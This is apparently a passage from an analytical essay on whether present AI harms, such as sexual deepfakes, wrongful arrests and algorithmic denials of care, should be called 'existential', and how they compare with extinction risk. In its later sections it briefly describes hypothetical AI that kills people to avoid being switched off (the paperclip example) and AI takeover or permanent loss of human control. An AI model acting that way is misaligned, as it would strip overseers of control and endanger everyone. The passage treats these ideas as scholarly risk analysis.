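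Scholars of international relations use "securitization" to mean persuading an audience that an issue threatens survival, so that it gets more attention and stronger measures than ordinary politics would give it. This can work even if the issue doesn't really threaten survival. The theory supports the premise that the label "existential" has power, but it doesn't follow that the label would keep that power if governments applied it to thousands of separate cases of blackmail.

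### Buolamwini and the "excoded"

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, published *Unmasking AI* on 31 October 2023, the day before Harris's speech. In an excerpt from the book, *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini (2023) writes that she does not believe AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents. The term "x-risk", short for existential risk, instead makes her think of people whom AI systems are harming now or may harm. She describes these people as "excoded".

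In Joy Buolamwini's examples, a hospital's triage system leaves a patient without care, a clinical algorithm rules somebody out for an organ transplant, and automated screening denies people a loan, a job interview or a home. She writes that nobody is immune but that people who are already marginalised are at greater risk. Penguin Random House's description of her book *Unmasking AI* attributes this greater risk to overlapping racism, sexism, colorism and ableism.

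In the panel discussion *AI Horizons*, Buolamwini described the excoded as people who stand to be "exploited, extorted, even exterminated". In an interview with Syed (2023), *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she counted Robert Williams among them. She also named Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her after a false facial recognition match, and who had contractions in a holding cell. Buolamwini included people whose faces or voices are copied with generative AI, such as Tom Hanks, whose AI double appeared in an advertisement for a service he had not endorsed. Deepfake abuse fits easily into this category.

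Her best argument for calling these harms existential is that some of them end people's lives, as when a patient dies because an algorithm wrongly refused him a transplant. She takes the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the harm institutions do when they prevent people from meeting their basic needs. In an interview with the radio programme Fresh Air, reproduced in WFDD's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she contrasted the acute violence of a gun or a bomb with the violence of having no adequate health care or housing. AI systems can, in her phrase, "kill us slowly" when they decide who gets care, insurance or an organ.

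Such deaths are hard to attribute to an algorithm, because one has to know what a person would have decided instead and whether the patient would then have lived. As the Lokken lawsuit shows, it can be hard to establish even whether the program or a person made the decision.

Another of her arguments is poor. She writes that existing systems that cause demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". But danger depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A cracked dam that has not yet burst may be more dangerous than a leaking pipe. The fear of extinction also doesn't depend on sentience, since a system could do enormous damage without being conscious.

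Her term is also too broad. In Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini explains being excoded as "being harmed by AI systems", with no minimum severity. A rejected loan application counts, and so does Hanks's advertisement, which was an affront to him but did not ruin his life. If existential risk means the risk of being excoded, then "existential" adds nothing to "harmful". It may be fairer to read her as saying which risk she cares about most than as offering a definition. The numbered argument is narrower, because it requires something to be destroyed.

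### Safe for whom?

Feminist researchers who study the Global South reach a similar view of present harms from a different starting point. They argue that the damage a deepfake does depends heavily on where the victim lives and who has power over her.

*Deepfakes, Real Harm*, by Arora, Bhatia and Zarzycka, tells the story of Neeta, a 19-year-old whom Bhatia met in a poor settlement in Delhi in 2019. Neeta was preparing to apply to university when her ex-boyfriend made fake nudes of her with image-editing software and spread them on social media. She could not convince her family or her neighbours that the pictures were fake. The neighbours blamed the family for educating her and letting her have a phone, and made them send her back to their native village, where she had little freedom. The same images might have caused a student in Amsterdam great distress without ending her education.

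Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) describe a worse case in *Geographies of Hope*. An 18-year-old woman was killed after a manipulated photo of her next to her boyfriend went viral. The photo might not have broken any rule by the standards of a content moderator in California.

Huang and colleagues conclude that anyone asking whether AI systems are safe must also ask "safe for whom, by whom, and under what conditions". They criticise the European Union, the United States and China for defining safety by what institutions want to control, with too little regard for what survivors experience. In their account, the EU's approach favours risks that officials can quantify, and gendered abuse is hard to quantify. They also object to treating this abuse as a purely individual harm. In Ghana, Namibia and Senegal, people have used sexual deepfakes to discredit women in politics and journalism, and the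 harm extends beyond the women depicted.

The proposed "Gen(der) AI Safety" framework has five parts: alliances across cultures and sectors, policy that governments test and revise with the people it affects, collective rights over data, fairer design, and more power for survivors. It is modeled partly on a helpline that the Digital Rights Foundation runs in Pakistan. The helpline has received more than 20,000 cases, offers legal and psychological support, and recommends policy changes based on what callers report.

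The broad meaning needs evidence that fake images can destroy a person's liberty and prospects, not only upset her, and this work provides it. But neither case clearly involved generative AI. Neeta's ex-boyfriend used editing software in 2019, and the other picture was a manipulated photo that may not have required AI either. In both cases the worst harm came from what relatives, neighbours or a killer did next. The cases are relevant because AI makes such pictures easier to produce and more convincing, but better AI safety alone would not have protected either woman. Huang and colleagues recognise this, since their framework deals with social power as much as with software. They based it on an analysis of policy documents, advocacy texts and media coverage, and have not measured whether it reduces abuse.

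### Three senses of the word

When people call a present harm existential, they can mean that it ends a life, that it ends life as the victim knew it, or that it feels like one of these. Harris's four examples fare differently under each sense:

| Example | Ends a life | Ends life as the victim knew it | Feels like either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly man who loses his health plan | Yes, if he dies for lack of care | Yes, if he permanently loses his health, home or independence | Very likely, if he understands what he has lost |
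| Woman whose partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes | Sometimes, through suicide or killing | Sometimes, through lost work, family, education or freedom | Often, even if he never shares an image |
| Family of a wrongly imprisoned young father | Not usually | Yes, if he is away for years; doubtful after a night in a cell | Very likely |
| Democracy under a flood of disinformation | Yes, if the democracy itself collapses | Yes, if elections continue but no longer let voters remove a government | No, although its citizens may feel it |

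For the woman in Harris's example, the best evidence on all three senses comes from McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*. They interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, between November 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the harms under five headings, including "existential threat". Scholars were using the phrase for individual victims of this kind of abuse three years before Harris did.

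McGlynn and colleagues meant a continuing sense of danger that overshadows a person's life. One woman, whom they call Heather, wondered with every new message whether somebody was telling her that her pictures had been released. A man they call Stephen checked his phone so obsessively that his work suffered. For these people, the threat did harm whether or not anyone carried it out. An abusive partner can exploit that fear, and a woman who stays with him or keeps quiet to stop him sharing the images has already lost some of her freedom. McGlynn and colleagues compare the effect to coercive control, a pattern of domestic abuse in which one partner dominates the other's daily life.

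Under the heading "social rupture", they also describe people whose lives divided into a before and an after. A woman they call Anna dyed her hair and deliberately gained weight so that nobody would recognise her from the videos. She said the person she had been was "gone" and that she was rebuilding a new part of herself. This is close to the end of life as she knew it, although the loss may not have been permanent, since she spoke of rebuilding.

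Some cases come close to the literal sense of "existential". A woman referred to as Louise took an overdose after someone threatened to share sexual images of her. A review from the Social Science Research Council reports that the distribution of private images has led to suicide.

The interviews show that such ruin happens, but not how often. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through social media advertisements, and people hardly affected by the abuse had less reason to come forward. Very few participants were victims of altered images. Rackley, Gavey and colleagues, members of the same team, accept in their later work *Harms of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that the abuse may have little impact on some people's lives.

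Of the three senses, feeling is the easiest to establish and the least useful for a definition. A person can feel that her life is over and recover within a year, or suffer a serious loss without feeling anything because she never learns that an algorithm rejected her or that strangers are sharing her picture. An institution has no feelings, so this sense cannot cover Harris's example of democracy. Yet Harris chose the verb "feel" in her speech, and journalists quickly dropped it. The White House's *VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI* lists press coverage that includes the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

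The literal sense is clear but leaves out most of the harm that Harris had in mind. The broad sense is therefore best defined as the end of life as the victim knew it, where the loss is drastic and lasting. By that definition, some deepfake abuse is existential for the victim, but much of it is not.

### Car crashes, police stations and other words

Even this stricter version covers far more than AI. A car crash that leaves the driver with permanent brain damage is existential for the driver, and a bankruptcy can be existential for a family that loses its home and never recovers. A defender can accept this, because people also use "fatal" for both one person's injury and a plague that kills millions, and nobody finds the word confusing. On this view, anyone who calls a harm existential also needs to say who it is existential for.

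This reply defends the definition but weakens the rest of the argument. If every town has dozens of existential threats on any given day, a government can no longer use the label to decide what to treat as an emergency. But the reason for extending the label to present harms was to get governments to treat them as emergencies.

A defender might limit the claim to ruin that AI causes, but then a bankruptcy would count as existential if an algorithm refused the loan and not if a banker did. One faulty algorithm can reject thousands of people, and one correction can help them all. Those are good reasons to regulate it, but they have no bearing on whether the harm is existential.

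A threat can be existential for one woman and still belong to a different area of policy from a threat to humanity. She may need a lawyer, a safe place to stay and the quick removal of images, none of which can come from government scientists who test AI models for help with bioweapons. Defenders of the label can answer that they want both threats treated as equally urgent and don't need one agency to handle them. They can also point out that the same product sometimes poses both risks. xAI decided what Grok would do with a photograph of a real woman, and a developer that tests a model for dangerous weapons advice before release can also test how it responds to undressing requests. This is a strong argument for putting deepfake abuse on the AI safety agenda, but it is equally strong whether or not anyone calls the abuse existential.

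Many people who take these harms seriously do not call them existential. Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey, both Democrats, welcomed Harris's speech on the day she gave it in a statement titled *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023). They praised her "inclusive definition of AI safety" and her defence of civil and privacy rights, and they called on Congress to pass comprehensive laws. They supported her claim about policy without committing themselves to her use of "existential", a word that does not appear in their statement. An essay in Scientific American goes further and dismisses "existential risk" as "fearmongering terminology", so it presumably would not support extending the term to more harms.

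The best reply is that Harris was speaking in November 2023, when governments were meeting at Bletchley because of warnings about extreme risks. She could have said "grave" or "life-ruining", but neither would have challenged the assumption that the most serious dangers were those to humanity as a whole. By asking whether a threat was existential for one woman, she made her audience compare it with those dangers. That justifies a rhetorical question in a speech, but it is a much weaker reason for changing a definition, because the question's effect came from the contrast with the narrow meaning her listeners already had in mind.

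Using the word "existential" also creates a risk for victims. McGlynn and colleagues distinguish the wrong of image-based abuse from the harm that follows. Making or sharing a sexual image without consent violates a person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy even if she copes well afterwards, and they warn against expecting victims to respond in a particular way. If officials gave serious attention only to harms they considered "existential", a woman who kept her job and her friends might have to explain why her case still mattered. Harris did not propose such a test, and the risk arises only if police, courts or regulators adopt the word in the criteria they apply.

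## The case for keeping the word for extinction and irreversible catastrophe

A person can accept that a deepfake threat may end a woman's life as she knew it and still want a different word for human extinction. The reasons for keeping "existential" narrow concern the scale and finality of extinction, the information officials need from the word, and how few institutions deal with the risk. A claim that extinction deserves priority over harm to individuals underlies these reasons, but people can reject that claim and still keep the narrow meaning.

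### Nobody left to recover

Extinction would leave nobody to respond or learn from the mistake, whereas somebody survives almost any other harm. Robert Williams, for example, got out of custody, sued, and won both money and new rules for the Detroit police. Even when a victim dies, relatives can go to court, legislators can change the law and engineers can fix the program that failed. These responses don't help the dead, whose loss is as irreversible for them as extinction would be, but they may protect the next person.

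Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people who are alive now, so this argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's enormous numbers of future lives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Someone who cares nothing for unborn generations can therefore still treat extinction as a separate category of harm.

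The narrow meaning of "existential risk" covers extinction and also disasters that people survive but can never undo. The examples in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) include a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove and a permanent loss of human power to AI systems.

It is hard to know in advance what humanity could recover from. Cremer and Kemp call the line between existential and other global catastrophes hazy and arbitrary, and point out that forecasters struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. This makes it hard to decide whether a severe pandemic or a nuclear war counts as existential, but a single case of blackmail clearly does not.

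### Acting before the first case

Governments mostly learn about harms from incidents. A regulator can count complaints about sexual deepfakes, find out which products people use to make them, try a rule and tighten it if it fails. X restricted Grok's image generation twice within a week in January 2026, and neither attempt fully worked. The restrictions came too late for the women in the pictures, but X could try again. Nobody can study a first case of extinction, so officials have to rely on tests, theory and near misses, and may have to stop a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

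When "existential" is used narrowly, officials can tell from the word that they should not wait for the first case before acting. They could no longer tell this if the word also covered a faulty health-plan algorithm. Writers could specify "existential for the patient" or "existential for humanity", but the qualifiers tend to disappear in headlines and summaries.

Even so, the label is an imperfect guide to which risks call for action before the first case. A nuclear meltdown or an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people also calls for such action, but neither is existential in the narrow sense. People who worry about extreme risks also use the term carelessly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. On the other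 side, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" when he criticised the Bletchley summit's focus. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists repeatedly report Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as his estimate for extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments* proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, since that is what the current debate is mostly about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concentrates on biological extinction, but as a choice of focus, and it does not treat "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" as synonyms. It recommends that researchers distinguish between mass death, the collapse of civilisation, extinction and permanent loss of control, because these differ in their causes and in what survives.

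The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of the priority that some researchers give to existential risk, limits his own papers to extinction. He told Pierson and Gibert in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their podcast Bio(un)ethical, that extinction allows clean models because it is clear what happens afterwards: "There's nothing else." He would like people to police such terms more.

An extinction-only definition would be easier to apply than Bostrom's or Ord's, but it would leave out permanent tyranny, which, like extinction, has to be stopped before it starts. Either version is clearer than a definition that includes every harm that ruins someone's life.

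*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) opposes dividing the discipline sharply between existential and other harms. But researchers could work on both and still use different words for them, just as hospitals treat both broken wrists and heart attacks without calling them the same thing.

### Who already deals with it

Existing institutions are usually responsible for dealing with harms to individuals. Police investigate threats, courts hear claims for damages, and regulators supervise insurers and employers. If an algorithm wrongly ends a man's nursing care, his family can hire a lawyer and produce his contract. Victims can also testify, talk to journalists and vote. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and the people it would kill have not yet suffered an injury that would lead them to organize. On this view, an extra official or million pounds can do more good preventing extinction than reducing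 present harms, because so few people work on preventing it.

But an institution can be responsible for a harm and still neglect it, as when police dismiss a woman's report of fake nudes. Victims in the survey by Umbach and colleagues more often found going to the police unhelpful than helpful.

How neglected a risk is also changes over time, so neglect can justify spending money in a particular place at a particular time, but it is a poor reason for a definition. If a government hires a hundred people to study extreme risks from AI, the argument for hiring the next one becomes weaker, but the meaning of "existential" stays the same.

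### Reactions to Harris's speech

The day after Harris gave the speech, Colwell attacked it in *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, an article in the British magazine The Spectator. Much of the article is ridicule. Colwell calls the speech "14 minutes of waffle", makes fun of the embassy's architecture and includes an AI-made picture of Harris in a ball pit. He also makes two arguments.

One argument is that the harms are old. Insurers already dropped elderly people by mistake, courts already imprisoned the innocent, and disinformation predates AI. But an old harm can become much more common when a new tool makes it easier to cause. Cyberattacks and biological weapons also predate modern AI, so the argument would count against the extreme risks too. Colwell quotes the deepfake example but never answers it, and it is the hardest of the four for his argument because AI has made this kind of blackmail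 much easier.

Colwell also argues that "not everything is about civil rights", because the technology might kill everyone. If it might, that is an excellent reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't mean Harris was wrong to mention civil rights as well. In advising readers to pick a side, Colwell assumes a conflict between the two concerns that he does not demonstrate.

People who worry about extinction made a more careful complaint online. Because Harris moved on so quickly from threats to humanity, they inferred that she did not really fear extinction. They thought nobody who did would put one man's trouble with his health insurance alongside it. Others replied that a politician might find it easier to win support for regulation by talking about harms that voters recognise, and that rules on present harms could make later rules on extreme risks more likely.

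Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, published when Harris looked likely to become the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, read the same speech favourably. It took her remark that AI might endanger humanity's existence as a sign that she takes the risk seriously, and noted that she considered companies' voluntary commitments insufficient. The speech is weak evidence for either reading of her private beliefs. The online critics do have a point about vocabulary, since using one word for two harms invites listeners to think them comparable in size. Harris asked whom each harm was existential *for*, which is not the same as ranking them equally, but a listener could easily miss the difference.

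### Ranking the two kinds of harm

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks from AI. It criticises a Nature editorial that urged readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid wasteful specialisation. But it acknowledges that resources are limited. A government with one budget will sometimes have to choose between the two, and the usual method is to compare expected values, meaning the good each option would do multiplied by its probability of success.

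Suppose two programmes cost the same. One cuts the risk of human extinction this century by one in a million, for instance from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. The other prevents 100,000 cases of deepfake abuse. The figures for both programmes are invented. The world population is about 8.2 billion.

The first programme saves 8.2 billion × 0.000001 = 8,200 lives in expectation. The deepfake programme, which prevents 100,000 cases of abuse, is equally good if one case is as bad as 8,200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.082 of a death, or about a twelfth. It is better if a case is worse than that.

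Whether a twelfth is too high or too low depends on how badly the abuse harms its victims. One way to estimate that is to count lost years of good life. If an average death takes away 40 years, and an average victim's life is a fifth worse for five years, each victim loses the equivalent of one year. One case then weighs 1/40 as much as a death, so 100,000 cases weigh as much as 2,500 deaths, and the extinction programme comes out ahead by more than three to one.

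If the policy cuts the risk of extinction by only one in ten million, it saves 820 lives in expectation, and the deepfake programme comes out ahead by about three to one. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect on extinction risk to within a factor of ten, so either could easily rank higher.

| Who counts | Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Weight of one case at which the programmes tie |
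|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 in 10 million | 820 | 0.0082 of a death |
| People alive now | 1 in a million | 8,200 | 0.082 of a death |
| People alive now | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 0.82 of a death |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 1 in a million | 10 billion | 100,000 deaths |

The last row shows how much the comparison depends on future generations. With 10^16 lives at stake, the deepfake programme could match the other only if a single case were as bad as 100,000 deaths, which nobody believes. If the cut in risk were ten times smaller, the figure would still be 10,000 deaths. Far fewer future people are enough to decide the comparison. With 100 billion lives at stake, about twelve times the present population, and a cut of one in a million, a case of deepfake abuse would have to be as bad as a death for the programmes to tie.

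Calling deepfake abuse existential, or no longer calling extinction existential, changes none of these calculations. Someone could also conclude that the deepfake programme is the better use of money and still prefer the narrow meaning because it is clearer.

### How good are the probabilities?

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who previously worked on these questions at Oxford, accepts much of the moral theory behind such sums but objects to the numbers. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, he argues that Bostrom's calculation makes a huge task look tiny. Bostrom imagines reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, but the relevant risk is spread over the billion years that humanity might otherwise survive.

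For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, Thorstad says the average risk per century would have to fall to about one in a million. (If the risk is the same in every century, the limit is about 1.8 in a million.) Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, put the risk this century at more than one in ten. Making this century slightly safer is a much smaller achievement than keeping every later century almost perfectly safe.

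A high risk of extinction also reduces the value of survival. Thorstad compares a 34-year-old and a 95-year-old who are each offered a gruelling treatment with a 50 per cent chance of success. The younger patient has far more reason to accept, because decades of life may follow. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, it is more like the older patient, because it can expect less time after surviving.

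In the invented example, a constant risk of 20 per cent per century means that surviving this century would secure only five centuries on average, including this one. With 8.2 billion lives in each, 41 billion lives are at stake instead of 10^16. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million then saves 41,000 lives in expectation, and the programmes do equal good if one case of deepfake abuse is 0.41 times as bad as a death. Counting future generations still multiplies the expected lives saved by five, but no longer by more than a million.

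Defenders of the larger numbers usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. If it fell to one in a million per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, and the programme would save roughly 8.2 billion lives in expectation. Nearly all of the difference between 41,000 and several billion comes from a belief about how safe the distant future will be. Thorstad finds that belief hard to justify, because people who hold it generally blame today's high risk on powerful technology but must also expect the risk to drop by four or five orders of magnitude while technology keeps advancing.

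Thorstad also doubts some estimates of future population, which assume that people will fill whatever space can support them. In rich countries, people have fewer children than it takes to replace themselves. When he raises any one of these problems, people tend to answer that the future is so vast that the argument would hold even if the estimate were eight or nine orders of magnitude smaller. Thorstad accepts that this reply may work once, but the margin runs out if the same person has to reduce the estimate for population, later risks and the time of perils. In the example, if a case counts as 0.025 of a death, the programmes are equal only once Bostrom's figure is divided by four million.

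These criticisms weaken the case for giving extinction overwhelming priority for the sake of future generations. They don't affect the figure of 8,200 lives saved among people alive now, but that figure assumes a one-in-a-million cut in risk, and the evidence for such a cut is thin. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they consider a questionable way to find out whether AI is an existential risk. Even with a good estimate of the total risk, a government would not know how much one programme reduces it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than their supporters think, present harms from AI become relatively more important, as do problems such as poverty and global health.

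An unknown probability is not zero, and the deepfake programme also rests on a guess. But after a few years researchers could check how many cases the programme had prevented, whereas they could never observe a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk.

### Small chances and small harms

On some moral theories, harms can't simply be added up. Many people think it would be wrong to let one person die to spare any number of others a headache, since no one with a headache has a complaint comparable to the dying person's. A moderate version, called partial aggregation, lets smaller harms add up against a death only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Incidents that the victims found funny would then never count against a death, however many there were, though an incident that ended a girl's education might. Only the grave cases among the 100,000 would count, which favours the extinction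 programme.

The opposite problem arises because the extinction programme improves each living person's chance of survival by only one in a million. If we compare how much each individual stands to gain, a woman whom the other programme would save from probable blackmail has a much stronger claim than any of the 8.2 billion people alive. Supporters of the extinction programme can answer that if extinction comes, each victim will lose everything and have at least as strong a complaint as the woman. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or their losses afterwards, and in this case the answer determines which programme to prefer.

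Reasoning about tiny probabilities can also lead to what decision theorists call fanaticism, the willingness to accept any finite loss for a minute chance of an infinite reward. One way to avoid this is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but one in a million is not obviously low enough to ignore. A car journey of a few hundred kilometres carries roughly that risk of death, and governments spend heavily on road safety.

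The comparison with roads is still imperfect. A safety measure that cut everyone's risk of dying in a crash by one in a million would almost certainly save about 8,200 people. The extinction programme would save as many in expectation, but it has a 999,999 in a million chance of saving no one. A government that wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody has a reason to prefer the road measure. That reason is weaker for a government that can fund many programmes, because it can accept that some will probably save no one.

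We also have duties to particular people. When a woman reports that her partner is threatening her, the police owe her an investigation, even if the money would save more lives in expectation elsewhere. This seems right, and it means that some help for victims should not be part of the ranking. But it doesn't show that the deepfake programme in the example should take priority over the other one. The deepfake programme prevents future cases, and nobody knows yet whom either programme would help.

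### Who should set the weights?

Someone has to decide whether a case of deepfake abuse weighs a twelfth of a death and whether unborn people count as much as living ones. Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, object to leaving such judgements to the small group that dominates their field. They describe its founding approach as a combination of three beliefs:

- Humans should be free to become something beyond human.
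- The best future contains the largest total of well-being.
- The far future usually matters most.

They consider this combination rare among the world's population. Even among philosophers, only 23.6 per cent in a survey they cite identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, and fewer still would accept the version this approach needs.

These values affect what counts as an existential risk as well as how risks are ranked. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable living without major technological progress. Many people would be delighted with the second outcome. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable, and to use surveys and democratic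 deliberation for the ethical questions.

Cremer and Kemp concede that a view can be unrepresentative and still be correct. A majority could also be wrong about extinction, and a vote would leave out future generations. But they worry about letting a few people act on contested values when the consequences fall on everyone. The same worry applies to deciding how much weight to give deepfake abuse. An expert on extinction has no special knowledge of what a fake nude does to a 15-year-old, and victims could reasonably expect a say in that decision.

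Cremer and Kemp's criticism supports part of the case for a narrow definition. They think most people would agree that extinction is bad, whatever else they value, but that agreement is much harder to find once the definition includes the loss of humanity's "potential". A definition limited to extinction would therefore need fewer contested judgements than Bostrom's. A narrow definition could also include dystopias that almost everyone would reject, which Cremer and Kemp suggest identifying before trying to agree on what humanity's potential is.

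## The view that present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

People who keep the narrow meaning of "existential" can still worry that present harms contribute to existential risk. No single wrongful arrest or fake video could cause an existential catastrophe, but supporters of the accumulative view think many such harms together might help cause one.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

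*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. On the accumulative route, many less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

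She compares the accumulative route to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. Both routes end in an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense. She criticizes people who treat existential and social risks as separate subjects, and cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as one example.

Kasirzadeh's argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance can spread along the connections, grow as each failure causes others, and eventually tip the whole system into a different state. An electricity grid can fail like this when one power station goes down and the others cannot carry the extra load. Kasirzadeh applies the idea to the economy, politics and the military, which depend on one another and which AI may disturb all at once.

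### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 all of these have become severe:

- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals hijack networked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
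- Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as autocracies do, and people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.
- Discriminatory profiling and breaches of privacy are routine.

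The collapse then runs as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots spread. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make only minor errors, fail more seriously under the abnormal conditions.
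5. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The scenario's trigger is a weak point. In Kasirzadeh's general account, a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger here is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would devastate a healthy society too. So it is hard to tell how much of the disaster the earlier harms caused.

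A bigger problem is showing that the collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from Covid-19. A stronger reply would be that past collapses were regional and left functioning societies elsewhere, whereas a global one would leave no outsiders to help. Even then, someone defending the view would need to explain why humanity would never recover, rather than recover over centuries.

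Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any of this. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, and wants researchers to test it with computer simulations. Both sides of the debate lack detail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers on catastrophic AI risk rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems could come to threaten humanity.

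### Present AI as a risk factor

An earlier and more modest version of the idea does not require a general collapse. Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to develop or use weapons that could end civilisation. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI is already a risk factor in several ways.

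One channel is rivalry between states, since a race to build better AI could raise the chance of war, discourage safety precautions and divert money from addressing other dangers. Another is the power of technology companies over governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country before the dispute was settled by agreement. Companies with that much leverage can also obstruct regulation. A third is AI surveillance, which gives states more power over citizens and could help a repressive regime last indefinitely.

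Deepfakes could contribute to an existential catastrophe most directly by making public information less reliable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that social media algorithms promote anger and falsehood, which polarises voters and makes politicians less willing to compromise. Convincing deepfakes add more false stories and let people dismiss genuine recordings of themselves as fake, an effect called the "liar's dividend". A public that cannot agree on the facts may respond badly to a pandemic, as the conspiracy theories about Covid-19 vaccines suggested, or fail to act on climate change.

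A made-up example shows how a risk factor works. Suppose the chance of a terrible engineered pandemic this century is 2 per cent and, if it happens, the chance that humanity never recovers is 5 per cent. The existential risk from the pandemic is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If distrust of governments raises the second figure to 6 per cent, the risk becomes 0.0012. Although distrust kills no one by itself, it has added 0.0002, or one in 5,000, to the existential risk.

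Nobody has real figures for how much each harm adds to the total risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compare the channels only by counting how many of their six sources of risk each one affects. Tension between states comes out as the most important because it affects five, while surveillance affects only one. They call such conclusions "speculative at best".

### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a cluster of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument that AI could cause one into three claims:

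1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentration of wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be great enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to amount to one.

The first claim is easy to believe, because some of these harms already exist. To support the second, Bales describes four ways in which AI could leave society less able to solve its problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Constant emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problems are. And rich people, who have the most power to act, could shield themselves from the damage and so have less reason to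 act than others.

That last mechanism resembles Whittaker's complaint that governments wait until a threat reaches the most privileged, but here the neglect also endangers everyone. The mechanism fits sexual deepfakes less well than it fits a failing public hospital, because famous and wealthy women are frequent targets and their money doesn't protect them.

The third claim is the most speculative, as Bales himself says. He suggests that a weakened society might let a few people or states seize lasting control, hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy society would have prevented. Unlike Kasirzadeh's argument, his doesn't require civilisation to collapse, because a permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe.

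Bales aims to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on cases where AI does more harm than good, and he acknowledges that harms can offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to stricter regulation that prevents other harms.

### Losing influence without a takeover

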